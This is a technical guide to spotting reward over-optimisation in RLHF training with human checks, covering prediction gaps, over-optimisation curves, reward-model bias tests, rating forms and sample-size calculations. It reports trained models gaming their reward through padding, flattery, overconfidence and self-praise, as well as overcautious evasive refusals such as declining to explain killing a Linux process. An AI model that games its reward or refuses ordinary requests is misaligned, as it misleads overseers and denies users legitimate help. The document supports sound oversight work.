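The reward score may never reveal over-optimisation. Training raises the score, so it can keep rising long after the policy's answers have started to get worse. Bajaj points out that in RLHF the reward curve looks healthy and the decline stays hidden until someone runs a separate evaluation.

A human check can give two kinds of warning: a widening prediction gap, or a fall in the human win rate from one check to the next. The gap usually appears well before the win rate falls, but it is weaker evidence that anything has gone wrong.

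### Why the gap usually opens first

Suppose that quality and the reward score both change smoothly during training, and that at first each step improves quality by as much as the score predicts. Later, quality falls while the score still rises. In between there must be a period when each step still improves quality, but by less than predicted. The gap between predicted and actual quality grows throughout that period, so it already exists when quality peaks. We can't infer from this argument how large the gap will be, or rely on it much if the policy discovers an exploit suddenly.

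Ordinary noise in the scores can also open a gap. Researchers call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law. In the earlier case, noise accounts for half of any gain in the score, so when the policy's average score has risen by 1, its true quality has risen by 0.5. The reward model then predicts a win rate of 73% and people give 62%, an 11-point gap even though the policy has only improved.

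*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidates will usually play less well than their height suggests. The paper calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a Bayesian estimate would discount the high scores. A team that knew half of every predicted gain was noise could close the gap between predicted and actual gains by halving its predictions.

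The discount stops working once the policy produces outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. This is extremal Goodhart, and the padded answers described earlier are an example. *Embedded Agency* describes it as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. It can also lower quality, which the simple noise just described can't do. Both widen the prediction gap, so a team can't tell from the gap alone which one it is seeing.

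A third cause, unrelated to optimisation, is a reward model that exaggerates differences in quality. If it exaggerates every difference by 25%, it will predict a 78% win rate where the true rate is 73%. A team can test for this before training by comparing the reward model's predicted probabilities with people's choices on held-out comparisons.

### Gao's simulated experiment

Measuring the full rise and fall of output quality with human raters takes many labels. In October 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a gold reward model, a larger reward model that stands in for human judgement. Bajaj describes their result as a fall in human preference, but no people rated the optimised outputs.

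The gold reward model was a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always choosing the one it scored higher. The team kept 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and recorded how the gold score changed. They also rescaled the small models' scores to make their predicted probabilities as accurate as possible on held-out comparisons. This reduces the risk that a gap between a small model's score and the gold score reflects only exaggerated scores.

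The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the curve well:

R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

Here R is the gold score relative to the initial model and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α mostly sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains run out. For best-of-N sampling, the formula was

R(d) = d (α − β d)

The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted results the team had not yet seen, up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

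To find where quality peaks under reinforcement learning, set the slope of the curve to zero:

dR/dd = α − β ln d − β = 0

ln d = α/β − 1

d at the peak = e^(α/β − 1)

Substituting this back into the formula gives a peak height of βd. Quality returns to the initial model's level when ln d = α/β, about 2.7 times as far from the initial model as the peak. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/(2β).

The reward model's score rises roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and α as the effect of regressional Goodhart. They attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, the regressional part of the gap grows from the start of training, while the β term eventually turns the curve downwards.

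Under reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every size of reward model, while β was smaller for larger ones. Because β appears in an exponent, modest changes in it move the peak a long way. With α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, quality peaks at a d of 7.4, or 55 nats. If β is 0.18, the peak is at 4.5, or 20 nats. A team can't calculate the peak in advance because estimating β for its own run requires the human ratings that the calculation was meant to replace.

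The policy's size mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that quality peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between the two reward models' scores. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training. Because they tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

### What a check would show during such a run

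An invented example shows the results a team might see from these curves. Each score is the log-odds of beating the initial model, so the logistic function converts it into a win rate. True quality and the reward model's score both follow the reinforcement learning formula with α = 0.45, but β is 0.15 for true quality and 0.05 for the reward model's score. At each check, people compare 400 pairs.

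| d | KL (nats) | Win rate when people judge | Predicted win rate | Gap, in standard errors | Fall since the peak, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 66.6% | 69.7% | 1.3 | – |
| 3 | 9 | 70.2% | 76.6% | 2.8 | – |
| 4 | 16 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 4.3 | – |
| 7.4 | 55 | 75.2% | 93.0% | 8.2 | 0 |
| 11 | 121 | 73.0% | 97.4% | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 225 | 65.9% | 99.1% | 14.0 | 2.9 |

At d = 4, the gap is nearly 10 points, which chance alone would rarely produce. The policy is still improving and won't reach its best until d = 7.4. By d = 11, quality has been falling since that peak, but the human win rate is only 2.2 points below its highest value. The standard error of the difference between two such checks is about 3.1 points, so the team would probably see nothing unusual in the win rate. They would have about a 10% chance of seeing a fall of at least two standard errors.

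The fall in the true win rate is hard to see because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. A checkpoint slightly past the best one is almost as good, so raters have little difference to detect. But the gap between the predicted and true win rates keeps growing there, because the predicted rate keeps climbing while the true rate levels off.

Suppose that d increases by 1 every 1,000 training steps. A check has an even chance of showing a gap of two standard errors at about step 2,500, and is almost certain to show one by step 4,000. Quality peaks at about step 7,400. The chance of seeing a fall of two standard errors in the win rate reaches even only at about step 13,600. In this example, the gap gives a warning several thousand steps before the peak, and the fall in the win rate gives one about 6,000 steps after it.

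The reward score gives no warning, because by the same formula it would keep rising until d reached about 2,980. That is a KL divergence of nearly 9 million nats, far beyond any real run.

These figures depend on values chosen for illustration. If the true β were 0.18, the gap would reach two standard errors a little sooner, at a d of about 2.2, but quality would peak at 4.5, so the lead would shrink by about half. Adding some regressional Goodhart would help the check. If the reward model's α were 0.50, the gap would reach two standard errors at about d = 2. The example also assumes 400 independent judgements. If raters differed as much as the earlier calculation assumed, the gap at d = 4 would be about 2.5 standard errors instead of 4.3.

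Comparing the later checkpoint with the best one makes a fall somewhat easier to detect. At d = 11, the policy would win 47.1% of comparisons with the checkpoint from d = 7.4. That is 1.1 standard errors below 50%, better than 0.7 but still not convincing. In a real run, nobody would know at the time which checkpoint was best.

### A gap doesn't prove harm

A team that stopped at the first clear gap would often stop too soon. In the example, stopping at d = 3 would leave the policy with a win rate of 70.2%, five points below what it could have reached. Stopping at d = 4 would leave it less than three points below. Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on how badly the answers might deteriorate and how much the extra quality matters.

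The same warning appears in a theoretical paper, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which analyses a stopping rule for when a team knows only a limit on how far the reward can differ from the true goal. The rule stops training before quality could fall, whichever goal within that limit is the true one. This is safe, but it gives up real improvement if the true goal is one of the more favourable possibilities. The paper suggests that the team could instead gather more information about the true goal at that point, which a human check would do when a gap appears.

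Some reward models can also withstand a lot of optimisation without any fall in quality. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold reward model and the others as the imperfect ones. When the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, its score barely fell under best-of-N sampling, whichever other model selected the responses. When the gold model was trained on data with 15% of the labels reversed, its score fell noticeably with nearly all the others.

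Wen and colleagues conclude that regressional Goodhart dominated in the first case and that more complicated effects mattered in the second. Pairs of reward models that agreed with each other about equally often could behave very differently under optimisation. Teams therefore can't predict whether a gap will turn into a decline from the accuracy figure they usually report for a reward model. However, best-of-N stays close to the initial model, so a curve that is flat under best-of-N may not stay flat under longer reinforcement learning.

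A fall in the human win rate is much better evidence of harm, if the raters, instructions and prompts haven't changed. A team that waits for this fall before stopping will rarely end a good run by mistake, but it will usually detect the harm after the best checkpoint has passed.

### How far to trust the curves

The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start of training, because it has quality rising infinitely fast at d = 0. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives without this flaw, but one extrapolated substantially worse and another needed an additional coefficient. In the invented example, the formula puts human preference for the policy slightly above the reward model's prediction when d is below 1, but this is a quirk of the mathematics and can be ignored.

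Gao and colleagues found it harder to fit a curve to the reward model's score than to the gold score. When they extended their fitted curves to higher KL, the reward model's actual scores were higher than predicted. The example uses the same kind of curve for the reward model, so it may understate how wide the gap between the two scores becomes late in training.

A larger problem is that the gold reward model isn't a person. Gao and colleagues published its scores for answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", selected by best-of-N sampling against a 12-million-parameter reward model.

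| N | Answer selected | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

On the riddle, the small model scored "a tornado" above "a sponge", while the gold model scored them the other way round. But the gold model gave its highest score to "a pothole". Most people would say the correct answer appeared at N = 10 and every later answer was worse. A check needs many prompts because scores for a single question jump around, while averages follow a smooth curve.

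Gao and colleagues state in the 2023 conference version of their paper that the method gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation. The gold model and the smaller ones have the same architecture, and their errors may be correlated. If both overrate an answer, the experiment counts it as good. They expect this underestimate to grow as the smaller model approaches the gold model in size. Real people might therefore see a wider gap, or an earlier decline, than the simulation shows. The gold score also misses cases where human labels don't match what people want.

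Later work supports the general shape of the curve, though still without human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons, with no separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. The rise and fall therefore also occurs outside experiments in which one reward model grades another.

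The newest follow-up looks at how the amount of comparison data limits the gains. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained smaller ones, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

gain ∝ √( min( ln M, KL ) )

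where M is the number of comparisons. While KL is small, the gain rises in proportion to d, much as Gao and colleagues found. Once KL passes roughly ln M, the data contain too little information to support further improvement, and more optimisation risks making the policy worse. Ten times as many comparisons would extend the useful range by only about 2.3 nats. The result held up when the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

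A team shouldn't use ln M as a stopping point for reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and an idealised version of KL-penalised training, both of which reweight the initial model's outputs. They left actual policy training and human preferences to future work. PPO typically uses far more KL for the same improvement. Collecting more comparisons delays the peak but is unlikely to remove the need for checks.

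### When the gap gives little or no lead

The smooth-curve argument assumes that the reward starts out as a reasonable guide to quality. In *Better Call Reward* it didn't, because the reward was a formula that counted citations, legal terms and words but gave no credit for a correct answer. The team tested three early checkpoints on 84 yes-or-no questions.

| Step (of 476) | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
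| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

Accuracy was already 6 points lower at step 30, when the reward had barely moved. With 84 questions, that drop could easily be chance, but the 17-point drop by step 45 is less likely to be. KL at step 45 was only 0.007 nats, thousands of times smaller than at the peak in the invented example. Reward and quality did not rise together early in training, so the gap had no time to build up before the decline.

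This was a single run with a deliberately crude reward. The scores from a reward model trained on human comparisons are normally somewhat related to quality at first, so teams should get more warning in most RLHF runs. But they can't assume that the first few hundred steps are safe.

The timing can also differ between runs that look alike. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models learning to code by reinforcement learning. The step at which exploitation took hold varied substantially between training recipes and even between repeated runs of the same recipe. The rate of exploitation at the start of training wasn't enough to predict that step, so they predict a range of likely onset steps rather than a single step. If RLHF runs vary in the same way, a lead time measured in one run would be a poor guide to the lead time in the next.

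### Has anyone measured the lead time with people?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this lead time with human raters. The human studies in the previous section found gaps, and some found declines, but none reports how many steps separated the first detectable gap from the peak in human ratings.

The closest study is a simulation that includes some human judgement. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) describes training runs built with a known flaw. An LLM judge graded answers against written criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen habit, such as praising itself. The team could then compare the training reward with the clean score, which left out the bonus.

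It defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which the average difference between the rewards had passed a threshold and the habit had become common among high-scoring answers. The team tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478 in the six runs where exploitation appeared, and two other runs showed none. In one run, the choice of thresholds alone moved the onset from step 301 to step 443. Even with full knowledge of the flaw, the onset can be uncertain by more than a hundred steps, and any lead time measured from it would be uncertain too.

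Five of the paper's authors also read 120 answers from before, around and after the onset in four of the runs, without knowing which period each came from. They labelled the habit in each answer as absent, emerging or dominant. On average, any two readers gave the same label to 85% of the answers, and all five agreed on 71%. People can therefore recognise a known exploit consistently. But these readers had been told which habit to look for, and raters in a real check would not know that. The paper also doesn't report when in training the readers would first have noticed the habit. Wang and colleagues timed only automatic detectors against the onset.

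Measuring this directly would require closely spaced checkpoints from several runs, each continued well past the peak in human ratings. Raters would judge answers to the same prompts at every checkpoint without knowing the training step or what fault to expect. The researchers could then record when the gap first became clear, when human ratings peaked and when their fall became clear.

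## Which qualities should reviewers rate?

Every check should include an overall preference, because that is what the reward model predicts and a team can't calculate the prediction gap without it. But people may like two checkpoints equally even though the later one has improved in one way and worsened in another. Separate ratings of a few qualities can reveal these changes.

### What an overall preference can hide

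In Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 project, seven labellers compared two summaries of a post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One covered more of the post but wrongly said the writer had doubts about trying dresses on. The other was accurate but missed the point of the post. Four chose the first and three chose the second. A policy could therefore move from accurate summaries to fuller but less accurate ones with little change in its win rate.

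The team also had labellers grade summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities:

- Coverage: how much of the post's important information the summary includes.
- Accuracy: whether the post supports what the summary says.
- Coherence: how easy the summary is to understand on its own.
- Overall quality: how well the summary represents the post.

One model's entire summary was "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do." A labeller gave it 7 for accuracy, 7 for coherence, 3 for coverage and 2 overall, so the separate grades show that its problem was poor coverage. Across the models, overall quality closely followed coverage. Coherence was high for all of them, so grading it would have done little to distinguish them, but coherence grades would have been lower for the garbled summaries that the over-optimised policy wrote.

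Overall scores can also give too little weight to serious faults. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered people's overall scores. Refusals lowered them the most, and factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them much less. A policy that refused less often but made more things up could therefore still get higher overall scores.

When two qualities conflict, the same person may also weigh them differently on different days. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to discuss a controversial hypothetical. A rater could mark the refusal up as safe or down as unhelpful. If raters score each quality separately, they don't have to settle that conflict, and the team can decide openly how much each quality matters.

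However, people can't rate each quality completely independently. In the 2023 study, annotators rated some outputs that answered a different prompt from the one shown. The mismatch should have lowered ratings for relevance but not for fluency, yet the results suggested that annotators struggled to separate such qualities from their overall opinion. So if every rating falls at once, a single fault may be the cause.

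In 2022, Bai and colleagues found a trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness when they investigated the policies that kept recommending therapy. They split held-out prompts into ordinary requests and attempts to provoke harmful replies, then tracked the reward scores on each group. On the harmful prompts, the policy's scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while on the ordinary requests they were still well within the usual range. The team concluded that their training had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness.

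Their explanation was that evasive replies, which scored well on harmful prompts, are much easier to learn than helpful answers. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem. They diagnosed the problem from reward scores, but a team can split human ratings by prompt type in the same way, since an average over harmful and ordinary prompts could hide the imbalance.

### Testing the reward model for biases

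A team can look for likely exploits before training by finding features that the reward model likes more than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, describe a practical method:

1. Have a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, such as jargon.
2. Have it rewrite the result to remove the feature. Both versions are then rewrites, which reduces the risk of mistaking a side effect of rewriting for a bias.
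3. Score both versions with the reward model, and ask three people which they prefer.
4. Count how often the reward model disagrees with the majority of the three.

One study collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models disagreed with it more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists, because people liked lists too. The team should therefore give priority to features on which people and the reward model disagree, since a strong preference for a feature is not enough reason to worry about it.

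Sycophancy needs different treatment because people often like it. In the same tests, they chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time. Comparing the reward model with human preferences can't reveal a fault that both share, so raters should be asked directly about flattery. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that an extremely sycophantic model can reach users.

Biases also change as developers try to remove them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded correct answer, with average lengths of 184, 171 and 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or padded. An older model favoured the padded version, as Stiennon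 and colleagues' model had favoured longer summaries. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a padded correct one. Raters should therefore be able to mark an answer as either too short or too long.

Fein and colleagues also tested confidence by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers, which reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. To test sycophancy, they took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The five models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

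Other tests need little new material. *BiasReducer* (2026) built one from existing human comparisons by keeping pairs in which the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much formatting. A team can do the same with its own comparisons that the reward model hasn't trained on, and count how often the reward model picks the longer answer. To test for needless refusals, the team can pair a refusal with a helpful answer to a harmless request that contains an alarming word. Lambert recalls a 2023 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process on the grounds that it would harm living beings. Such refusals have since become less prominent, but the test takes little work.

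The team needs to test the reward model it will use. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers weren't asking for advice. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the summaries with the pointless question about two thirds of the time, while their 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same comparisons, preferred them only about a quarter of the time.

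### Adding to the list and revising it

Tests of the reward model won't cover every quality that matters. A company may need its assistant to state refund terms correctly, even if nobody considered refunds when comparing answers for the training data. Such qualities belong on the list because training against the reward does little to preserve them.

Raters also need an open-ended question, because some exploits are hard to predict. *RewardExplainer* (2026) analysed 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six possible exploits. A team might expect some of them, such as needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language, but few would think to list putting numbers on uncertainty.

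The team should update the list of rated qualities whenever it changes the reward, because fixing one bias can encourage another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without a penalty for long answers. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, so a team that rated only length would have counted the penalty as a success. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their initial levels.

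A length penalty probably discourages hedging because hedges take words, and reward models already tend to favour answers that sound confident. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of older outputs can reliably distinguish a real fix from a shift to another bias. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the newly trained policy's outputs. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in their experiment, but a length penalty might still encourage it. When eight language models responded to Reddit users who were at fault in a dispute, the responses that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

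Raters should also answer each new question for some saved checkpoints, so that the team can tell whether the fault is new.

### Separating padding from useful length

People have to judge whether the extra words in a longer answer help, though a program can count them. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for length. The score from a gold reward model rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then fell steadily while the answers kept getting longer. In a run like that, a rule that treated any increase in length as a fault would flag a problem while the answers were still improving.

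Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much of their policy's lead came from length. They fitted a logistic regression to people's choices, which in its simplest form is

P(person prefers the policy's answer) = σ( a + b log(L / L_ref) )

where L and L_ref are the lengths of the policy's answer and the reference model's. At equal lengths the logarithm is zero, so the length-adjusted win rate is σ(a). In their project, this adjustment lowered the RLHF policy's win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 points, to roughly 65%.

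In an invented example, a is 0.2 and b is 0.7. People prefer the policy's answers 66% of the time when they are twice as long as the reference model's, but would prefer them only 55% of the time at equal lengths. The team can fit the same line to the differences in reward score for those pairs. If the reward model's b is 1.4, doubling an answer's length adds 0.97 to its score, although people's choices imply an increase of only 0.49. Unless the reward model exaggerates every kind of difference, this suggests that it overvalues length.

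The regression needs pairs with varied length ratios. If every policy answer is about twice as long as the reference, the regression can't separate the effect of length from other differences between the models. Comparing only answers of similar length is simpler, but it excludes the most heavily padded answers, which are the ones the team is worried about. An adjusted win rate can also penalise a policy whose longer answers contain more useful information, so it is best to report the ordinary win rate as well.

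### Which outputs should people read?

Reviewers should read a random sample of outputs to estimate how often each fault occurs, and a targeted sample to find exploits. Suppose a fault appears in 2% of all outputs and 20% of the highest-scoring ones. A random sample of 100 outputs has a 13% chance of containing no examples of the fault, while a sample of just 20 of the highest-scoring outputs has about a 1% chance.

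The two samples must stay separate in the results, because pooling them would overstate the fault rate. On average, the random sample would contain two faulty outputs and the high-scoring sample four, so the pooled rate would be 6 in 120, or 5%, when the true rate is 2%.

The targeted sample can include answers that training has made much more probable, as well as those with high scores or large gains in score. To find them, the team can calculate log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] for each answer and divide by the number of tokens, so that long answers don't dominate the selection. Some faults appear only with particular prompts, so the sample should also include requests that might provoke flattery or a needless refusal.

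Reading extreme cases can also show whether surprising ratings are justified. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated the first three sentences of news articles higher than the dataset's own summaries. The researchers examined the 20 cases, out of 143, in which the ratings most favoured the opening sentences. The labellers' preference turned out to be reasonable, because the dataset's summary left out a key point in 13 of these cases and included information that wasn't in the article in 10.

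### Do the raters agree?

If raters disagree about what a question means, a change in the answers is hard to interpret. Gwet's AC2 is a common measure of agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) calculates it separately for each quality, using the formula

AC2 = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

where A_o is the observed agreement and A_e is the agreement expected by chance. On a rating scale, near misses earn partial credit. In Meta's 2023 evaluations of Llama 2-Chat, AC2 for helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on which models the raters compared.

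The choice of agreement measure matters most for rare faults. *ChemExplain* (2026) explains that when most ratings fall in one category, common measures other than Gwet's can show low agreement even though the ratings are almost identical. Suppose two raters check 100 answers for needless refusals. Both say "no" for 92, and each rater alone says "yes" for a different 4. They agree 92% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, an older measure, is −0.04 because its formula estimates chance agreement at 92.3%. Gwet's method estimates chance agreement at 7.7%, giving 0.91.

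Neither number is much help here, because the raters never both marked the same response as a refusal. For rare faults, the team should also report how often both raters said "yes" when at least one did, which is 0 out of 8 in this example.

Labellers may agree less often as a policy improves. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, two labellers chose the same summary about 71% of the time when both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, and about 60% of the time when both came from the RLHF policy of the same size. The second figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Using the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

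### False alarms from a long list

Each added question increases the chance of a false alarm. If a team investigates any change larger than about two standard errors, random variation will trigger an alarm on a given question about 5% of the time. With six independent questions, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Over ten checks, the team should expect about three false alarms.

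Raising the threshold to about 2.6 standard errors brings the chance of any false alarm across the six questions back to about 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect. Alternatively, a team can keep the threshold at two standard errors and rate any quality that crosses it again on new prompts. The chance of a false alarm both times is 0.25% for one question, or about 1.5% across all six. This works well for slow changes, but a team that sees dangerous advice shouldn't wait for a second sample.

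### A short form for a chat assistant

Suppose the company that trains the customer assistant finds that its reward model favours long, confident and flattering answers. It could use this form:

| Question | Possible answers | Reason to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better overall? | A, B, both good, both bad | Needed for the prediction gap |
| Does the answer contain a factual mistake? | Yes, no, can't tell | Overall preferences may give mistakes too little weight |
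| Is the answer the right length? | Too short, about right, too long | The reward model favours long answers |
| Does it flatter the customer or accept a false claim? | Yes, no | The reward model favours flattery, and people may like it too |
| Does it sound more certain than it should? | Yes, no | The reward model favours confidence |
| Does it refuse or avoid a reasonable request? | Yes, no | Refusing can be an easy way to look safe |
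| Is anything else odd about it? | Free text | Finds faults missing from the list |

One group of raters makes the overall comparison, and another grades each response separately on the remaining questions. Otherwise, raters who have just chosen a favourite may judge its individual qualities too kindly. Using separate groups also keeps the overall comparison close to the task that produced the reward model's training data.

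The next table gives invented results for two checkpoints, with 400 random prompts for each. The calculation treats the judgements as independent.

| Result | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Change, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the initial model | 68% | 69% | 0.3 |
| Contains a factual mistake | 6% | 12% | 3.0 |
| Too long | 20% | 45% | 7.8 |
| Flatters or accepts a false claim | 5% | 9% | 2.2 |
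| Sounds too certain | 10% | 11% | 0.5 |
| Refuses a reasonable request | 3% | 4% | 0.8 |

The win rate has barely moved, but twice as many answers contain mistakes and more than twice as many are too long. Both changes pass the stricter threshold of 2.6 standard errors, so the team should investigate them before it continues training. The increase in flattery passes only the looser threshold, so it is a good candidate for a second round of ratings on new prompts. The true number of factual mistakes may be higher, since the form records only those that raters noticed.

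## How often should checks run, and on how many outputs?

A team with a fixed budget for human ratings can run a few large checks or many small ones. Large checks can detect small changes in quality, but they leave long stretches of training unexamined. The best split depends on how the policy goes wrong. A slow decline of a point or two between checks takes hundreds or thousands of comparisons to detect, but an exploit that spreads to half of all outputs is obvious to anyone who reads ten of them, so frequent small checks are better for catching it early.

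### Spacing checks by d

Checks are better scheduled by how far the policy has moved from its starting point than by time or training steps, though those are easier to use. Gao and colleagues measured this distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and in their simulated runs quality depended on d in the same way whatever the KL penalty. Without a penalty, d grows fairly steadily, so a team training that way can space its checks by steps.

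With a penalty, d usually grows quickly at first and then levels off. Suppose that after s steps d is 4 × (1 − e^(−s/2000)), an invented curve that levels off at 4. A team that checks every 2,000 steps would run its first check at d = 2.5, after 63% of the total increase, while its third and fourth checks would differ by only 0.13 in d. To check at d = 1, 2 and 3, the team would need to run checks at about steps 580, 1,390 and 2,770.

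Step counts from an earlier run can also mislead. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found that runs with the same KL penalty but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL. Some of its experiments therefore adjusted the penalty during training to keep KL near a target, such as 10 nats. In such a run, the policy can keep changing after d, its distance from the initial model, stops rising. A schedule based on d therefore also needs a maximum number of steps between checks.

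### How many comparisons does a check need?

The number of outputs each check needs depends on the smallest change the team wants to detect, the error rate (the chance of reporting a change when there is none) and the power (the chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size). An error rate of 5% and a power of 80% are common choices.

Suppose the policy's win rate against the initial model falls from 65% at one checkpoint to 60% at a later one. The number of comparisons needed at each checkpoint is

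n = [ z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates and p̄ is their average. The normal distribution gives z_α = 1.96 for the 5% error rate and z_β = 0.84 for the 80% power.

n = [ 1.96 × √0.46875 + 0.84 × √0.4675 ]² / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

With only 400 comparisons per checkpoint, the team would have about a 31% chance of detecting the fall.

Comparing the two checkpoints directly takes far fewer. If preferences combine as the logistic rule assumes, the later checkpoint should win 44.7% of comparisons with the earlier one. The team then has to distinguish 44.7% from 50%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the formula for testing one proportion against a fixed value:

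n = [ z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.447, this gives about 690 comparisons in total.

A direct comparison needs fewer outputs mainly because the team estimates only one win rate and compares it with exactly 50%. With a fixed reference, the team estimates two win rates, and having sampling error in both nearly doubles the variance of the difference between them. The difference is also slightly larger in a direct comparison, at 5.3 points instead of 5.

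| Win rate against the fixed reference falls from 65% to | Comparisons per checkpoint with a fixed reference | Comparisons between the two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 5,800 | 2,700 |
| 60% | 1,470 | 690 |
| 55% | 380 | 180 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons. Using the same prompts and reference answers at both checkpoints somewhat reduces the number needed for fixed-reference comparisons, because difficult prompts then affect both win rates. If the results on each prompt had a correlation of 0.2 between checkpoints, the team would need about 1,180 comparisons per checkpoint instead of 1,470.

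The prediction gap takes much less work to find. If people prefer the policy to the initial model 70% of the time and the reward model predicts 80%, about 165 comparisons between the two give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A team also needs fewer ratings if it tests only for a decline. In NIST's worked example, a factory manager wants to stop the production line only when the defect rate has clearly risen, so the test looks only for a rise. Testing only for a decline here reduces the number of comparisons from 690 to about 540. The calculations in the rest of this section use this kind of test.

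### Is it worth having several people rate each pair?

Three ratings of one pair contain less information than ratings of three different pairs, because people tend to agree about a pair. If m people rate each pair and their ratings have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of ratings = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

When raters choose each side equally often overall and any two agree on 70% of pairs, ρ is 0.4. With three ratings per pair, the team must then divide its total number of ratings by 1.8 to get the equivalent number of single ratings. To match 690 single ratings, it would need about 1,240 ratings over 414 pairs.

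One rating per pair is therefore better when prompts are plentiful. Several ratings make sense when suitable prompts are scarce or the team needs a reliable verdict on each answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used both approaches. Three people rated each of the 1,024 samples in its final comparisons between models, but during training only 5% of questions went to several labellers, which was enough to monitor agreement.

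### False alarms from repeated checks

Repeating a check raises the chance of a false alarm, just as asking a long list of questions does. With ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

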